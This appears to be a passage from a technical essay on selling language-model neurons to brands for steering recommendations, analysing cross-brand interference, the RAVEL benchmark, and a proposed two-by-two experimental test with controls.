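To find out whether competing brands share neurons, a researcher would have to compare their overlap with this small chance value. Suppose Hyatt and Hilton each had 800 neurons and shared 80 of them. That would be about 44 times as many as random sets share, which would be strong evidence that the brands are related. The two sets could still be called nearly orthogonal, because the cosine between them, with each written as a list of ones and zeros, would be only 0.1.

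Related concepts seem to share neurons when no penalty prevents it. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, developed a method that steers a model by adding a separately chosen amount to each neuron in a small set. They applied it to hundreds of concepts and found that concepts with related meanings had similar sets of neurons. These neurons were in the outputs of attention heads, so the result may not carry over to the FFN.

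### How disjoint sets can still interfere

The online score compares a neuron's effects on different brands, so a neuron with a positive score may still raise the rival's log-probability. Suppose a neuron adds 3 to Hyatt's log-probability and 2 to Hilton's. Its online score for Hyatt is 1, the same as if it added 1 to Hyatt's and nothing to Hilton's. If that score is high enough to put the neuron in Hyatt's set, doubling the neuron would also promote Hilton, about two thirds as much as Hyatt.

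This is possible because different neurons can write similar vectors into the residual stream. Suppose the first coordinate of the stream represents hotels in general, the second Hyatt and the third Hilton. A Hyatt neuron has output weights (0.8, 0.6, 0), and a Hilton neuron has (0.8, 0, 0.6). The cosine between these vectors is 0.64. If the Hyatt neuron has an activation of 2, doubling it adds (1.6, 1.2, 0) to the stream. The projection of this addition onto the Hilton neuron's output vector is 1.28, which is 64 per cent of what doubling an equally active Hilton neuron would give.

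Interventions on different brands can also interact across layers, because multiplying a neuron's activation also multiplies whatever earlier interventions have added to it. Suppose that promoting Hyatt in layer 10 raises the activation of a Hilton neuron in layer 20 from 1 to 1.3, and that the platform promotes Hilton by doubling that neuron's activation. Promoting Hilton alone adds 1 to the activation. Promoting both brands raises it to 2 × 1.3 = 2.6, a gain of 1.6, which is 0.3 more than the sum of the separate gains.

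Ernst and colleagues observed interactions between neurons in different layers of Llama 3.2 3B. They took the 16 neurons that a linear approximation predicted would most help the model translate from English to French, and changed some of them individually and in pairs. Some individual changes lowered the score of the correct word, although the approximation had predicted an increase. When they changed two neurons together, the best strength of change differed between the two.

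This is also a reason to be cautious about integrated gradients. The method measures the effect of raising a neuron from zero to its normal activation, while Yun and colleagues double that activation. If switching a neuron off hurts Hyatt, doubling its activation does not necessarily help Hyatt. The heatmaps show that doubling the activations of hundreds of neurons works on average, but not how many of those neurons contribute.

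### What the heatmaps can and cannot show

Yun and colleagues' heatmaps average over all pairs of brands, which can hide interference. Suppose promoting a brand alone adds 4 mentions in each of two pairs, but promoting its rival at full strength as well changes the gain to 7 in one pair and 1 in the other. The average gain is still 4, so a heatmap would show no interference even though the gain changed by 3 mentions in each pair. Advertisers would care more about their own pair than about the average.

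For each brand, Yun and colleagues also subtract the number of mentions without any intervention and rescale the results so that the largest increase is 1. An increase from 1 mention to 2 can therefore look the same as an increase from 1 to 20. Rescaling does not change the ratio of the rival's effect to the brand's own effect, so readers can estimate the average ratio from the colours. But the heatmaps don't show how much this ratio varies between pairs, or how much of the variation is noise. With only three prompts per pair, the results for any single pair could be very noisy.

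Counting mentions may miss some harm to rivals. If a model never mentions Hilton in its normal answers, promoting Hyatt cannot reduce Hilton's mentions. Any harm would appear only once the platform promotes Hilton as well.

The results do support the claim that each brand's own budget is the main influence on its mentions, at least on average. This is useful to a platform, and three models and sets of three brands gave the same pattern. But it is compatible with considerable overlap between brands. Suppose a brand's mentions increase by one unit for each unit of its own budget and by c units for each unit of its rival's. When both budgets vary over the same grid, the brand's own budget accounts for a share

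1 / (1 + c²)

of the variation. If the rival's effect is 30 per cent as large as the brand's own (c = 0.3), this share is 92 per cent. Even at c = 0.5, it is 80 per cent. A heatmap can therefore change mostly along one axis when the cross-effect is half as large as the intended effect.

### Measuring success and isolation separately

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for a related problem, tests whether an intervention can change one attribute of a thing without changing its other attributes. It scores the intended effect and the side effects separately. The data cover cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. A city's attributes include its country, language and continent.

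To change the continent of Paris, they run the model on a sentence about Tokyo and copy part of Tokyo's activations into Paris's. If the model then completes "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", the intervention has worked. If it still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French", the intervention has left the language alone. They define three scores:

Cause = share of prompts about the target attribute where the answer changes as intended
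Iso = share of prompts about other attributes where the answer stays the same
Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

Iso is averaged over the other attributes, so each counts equally. An intervention that does nothing has a Cause score of 0 and an Iso score of 100 per cent, which gives a Disentangle score of 50. An intervention that turns Paris into Tokyo in every respect also gets 50, because its Cause score is 100 per cent and its Iso score is 0. The table gives the Disentangle scores for Llama 2 7B, both on cities and other things that were not in the training data and on new wordings of the prompts.

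| What the method replaces | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Features of a sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Selected coordinates | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Selected coordinates, trained for isolation too | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| A learned subspace | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| A learned subspace, trained for isolation too | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Choosing individual coordinates worked less well than learning a subspace that can point in any direction. Training for isolation improved both methods. This matters for neuron auctions, which also select individual coordinates. However, Huang and colleagues selected coordinates of the residual stream, which need not be meaningful individually, and FFN neurons might work better.

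Some attributes were hard to separate with any of the five supervised methods. Changing a city's country tended to change its language too, and the same was true of latitude and longitude. Language and continent were easier to separate. Huang and colleagues found that replacing a larger part of the activation generally raised the Cause score but lowered the Iso score. A platform might face the same trade-off when it sells 800 neurons instead of 100, and averaging over all neuron counts would hide it.

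These scores need some changes for brands because Hyatt and Hilton compete for the same recommendation, whereas a city's language and continent are answers to separate questions. To test isolation without this competition, we could promote Hyatt and ask the model to choose between Hilton and Marriott. The Cause score would be the share of ordinary hotel questions on which promoting Hyatt makes the model recommend it.

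Iso can miss gradual changes because it measures only whether the answer stays the same. If promoting Hyatt reduces the probability that the model chooses Hilton over Marriott from 90 to 55 per cent, Hilton is still the more likely answer, so Iso would record no change. A test for brands should therefore measure probabilities as well.

### A two-by-two test

The simplest direct test of interference has four conditions: promote neither brand, only Hyatt, only Hilton, or both. In each condition, we measure Hilton's log-odds against a brand that nobody promotes, such as Marriott. Let L(x, y) be these log-odds, where x is 1 if we promote Hyatt and y is 1 if we promote Hilton. The effects on Hilton are then

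own effect = L(0,1) − L(0,0)
cross-effect = L(1,0) − L(0,0)
interaction = L(1,1) − L(1,0) − L(0,1) + L(0,0)

Suppose the four measurements are as follows:

| | Hilton not promoted | Hilton promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Hyatt not promoted | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Hyatt promoted | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Promoting Hilton raises its log-odds against Marriott by 1.2. Promoting Hyatt lowers them by 0.3, a cross-effect a quarter as large as the intended effect. The interaction is 0.9 − 0.1 − 1.6 + 0.4 = −0.4, so promoting Hilton raises its log-odds by only 0.8 when Hyatt is promoted too. With both promoted, Hilton is 2.5 times as likely as Marriott, compared with 3.7 times if the two effects added.

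Measuring odds relative to Marriott removes output competition, but also any effect that raises all hotel names equally. We would need a second comparison, with words that are not hotel names, to see whether promoting Hyatt makes the model more likely to name any hotel. Repeating the measurement with Hyatt and Hilton swapped would show whether the interference is one-way.

Yun and colleagues could already compute a rough version of this test. Their grids include all four conditions, with 800 neurons for each promoted brand, and they could count mentions of unpromoted brands in the same answers. Mention counts are harder to interpret than log-odds, but calculating the interaction for each pair would show how much individual pairs differ from the averages.

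### Baselines and ceilings

The effect of an intervention can depend on the brands' starting probabilities, which vary with the wording of the question. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models about brands in 42 categories. In 26 categories, the most common answer changed between prompts that asked for a brand and prompts that asked for several recommendations and then a single pick. For hotels, it changed from Marriott to Hyatt. An intervention promoting Hyatt would therefore start from different baselines on the two kinds of prompt, and could change Hyatt's share by different amounts even at the same strength. Comparing all four conditions on the same prompts, and repeating the comparison with several wordings, would avoid mistaking this difference for interference.

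If a model already recommends a brand almost every time, promoting that brand cannot measurably increase its recommendations. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three commercial models lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. When the products had identical descriptions, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. Promoting it could not have increased its recommendations, even if doing so changed the models internally. In direct comparisons between a real and an invented brand, the invented one won at most 6 per cent of the time when the products were equal, but 64 to 80 per cent of the time after the smallest improvement they tested. Near such a threshold, a small internal change can look like a large effect of one brand's intervention on the other brand.

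Measuring whether an answer mentions a brand at all can run into the same problem. In *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, Żatuchin (2026) asked three AI systems 250 questions about products and services. In the first round, for 204 of the questions, at least one studied brand appeared in 80 per cent or more of the answers.

The number of brands in an answer also affects how often two brands appear together. If a model names two of ten brands at random, Hyatt appears in 1/9 of the answers that name Hilton and in 2/9 of those that don't, because Hilton fills one of the two places. When answers vary in length, the pattern can reverse, since long answers tend to name both brands. Żatuchin notes that such associations cannot show that one brand displaces another. An experiment that deliberately promotes brands can show this, but it should still record how many brands each answer names.

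Reading probabilities directly from the model avoids much of this difficulty. In 30 sampled answers, a brand with a probability of 98 per cent and one with 99.9 per cent would usually look the same, although their log-odds are 3.9 and 6.9. When a model's probabilities are accessible, Parikh shows it a short list of brands, starts its reply with "I'd pick", and adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each name. He shows each list in both orders, because models without further training tend to favour the brand that comes first. A two-by-two test could use the same method and then check a sample of complete answers, since a change in the next few words may not reflect how the model writes a whole recommendation.

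### Controls and measured overlap

Doubling the activations of any 800 neurons may disturb a model, so the test needs a control with random neurons. These should match the chosen neurons in layer, activation, and output weight length. Otherwise the comparison could reflect how active the neurons are. If doubling the random neurons changes Hilton's log-odds as much as doubling Hyatt's neurons does, the cross-effect isn't specific to Hyatt.

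Promoting a third hotel brand, such as Radisson, would show whether the cross-effect is specific to Hyatt or common to hotels, and promoting Nike would show how much of it comes from promoting any brand. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* made a similar comparison using another entity's neuron. Running the test with and without restoring the FFN vector's length would measure how much interference that step causes.

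Studies should report the results for each pair, with a margin of error based on the variation between prompts. If the cross-effect for one pair has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, the average over three prompts has a standard error of 0.29, about as large as the cross-effect in the example above. With 50 prompts, the standard error falls to 0.07.

A further step would test whether overlap explains the differences between pairs. With doubled activations, Hyatt's chosen neurons in one layer add the vector

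Δ_A = sum of h_i·w_i over the chosen neurons

to the residual stream, before any change from restoring the length. A researcher could compute this vector for every brand and then fit the line

cross-effect of A on B = β₀ + β₁·cos(Δ_A, Δ_B) + error

to all the pairs, after dividing each cross-effect by the size of the push. If near-orthogonality is what protects brands from each other, β₁ should be clearly positive and β₀ close to zero. A large β₀ would mean that brands interfere even when they write perpendicular vectors. The number of shared neurons would be useless as a predictor if the online score had made it zero for every pair.

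The pairs should cover a wide range of overlaps, from close competitors such as Hyatt and Hilton to unrelated brands such as Hyatt and Spotify. Twenty brands give 380 ordered pairs, but these are not independent observations, because each brand appears in 38 of them. Repeatedly shuffling the brand labels of the measured overlaps and refitting the line would show how large a slope can arise by chance.

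The cosine probably predicts the cross-effects less well than the dot product, summed over the layers, of Δ_A with the direction in which Hilton's log-odds against Marriott change fastest. If the dot product predicts them well and the cosine does not, the angle between the brands' vectors is the wrong quantity for a platform to check.

Repeating the experiment with and without the online penalty would test more directly whether disjoint neurons keep cross-effects small. The brands and prompts would be the same, so any difference in cross-effects would come from the choice of neurons. If the penalty made no difference, keeping the brands' neurons separate could not explain the small cross-effects that Yun and colleagues found.
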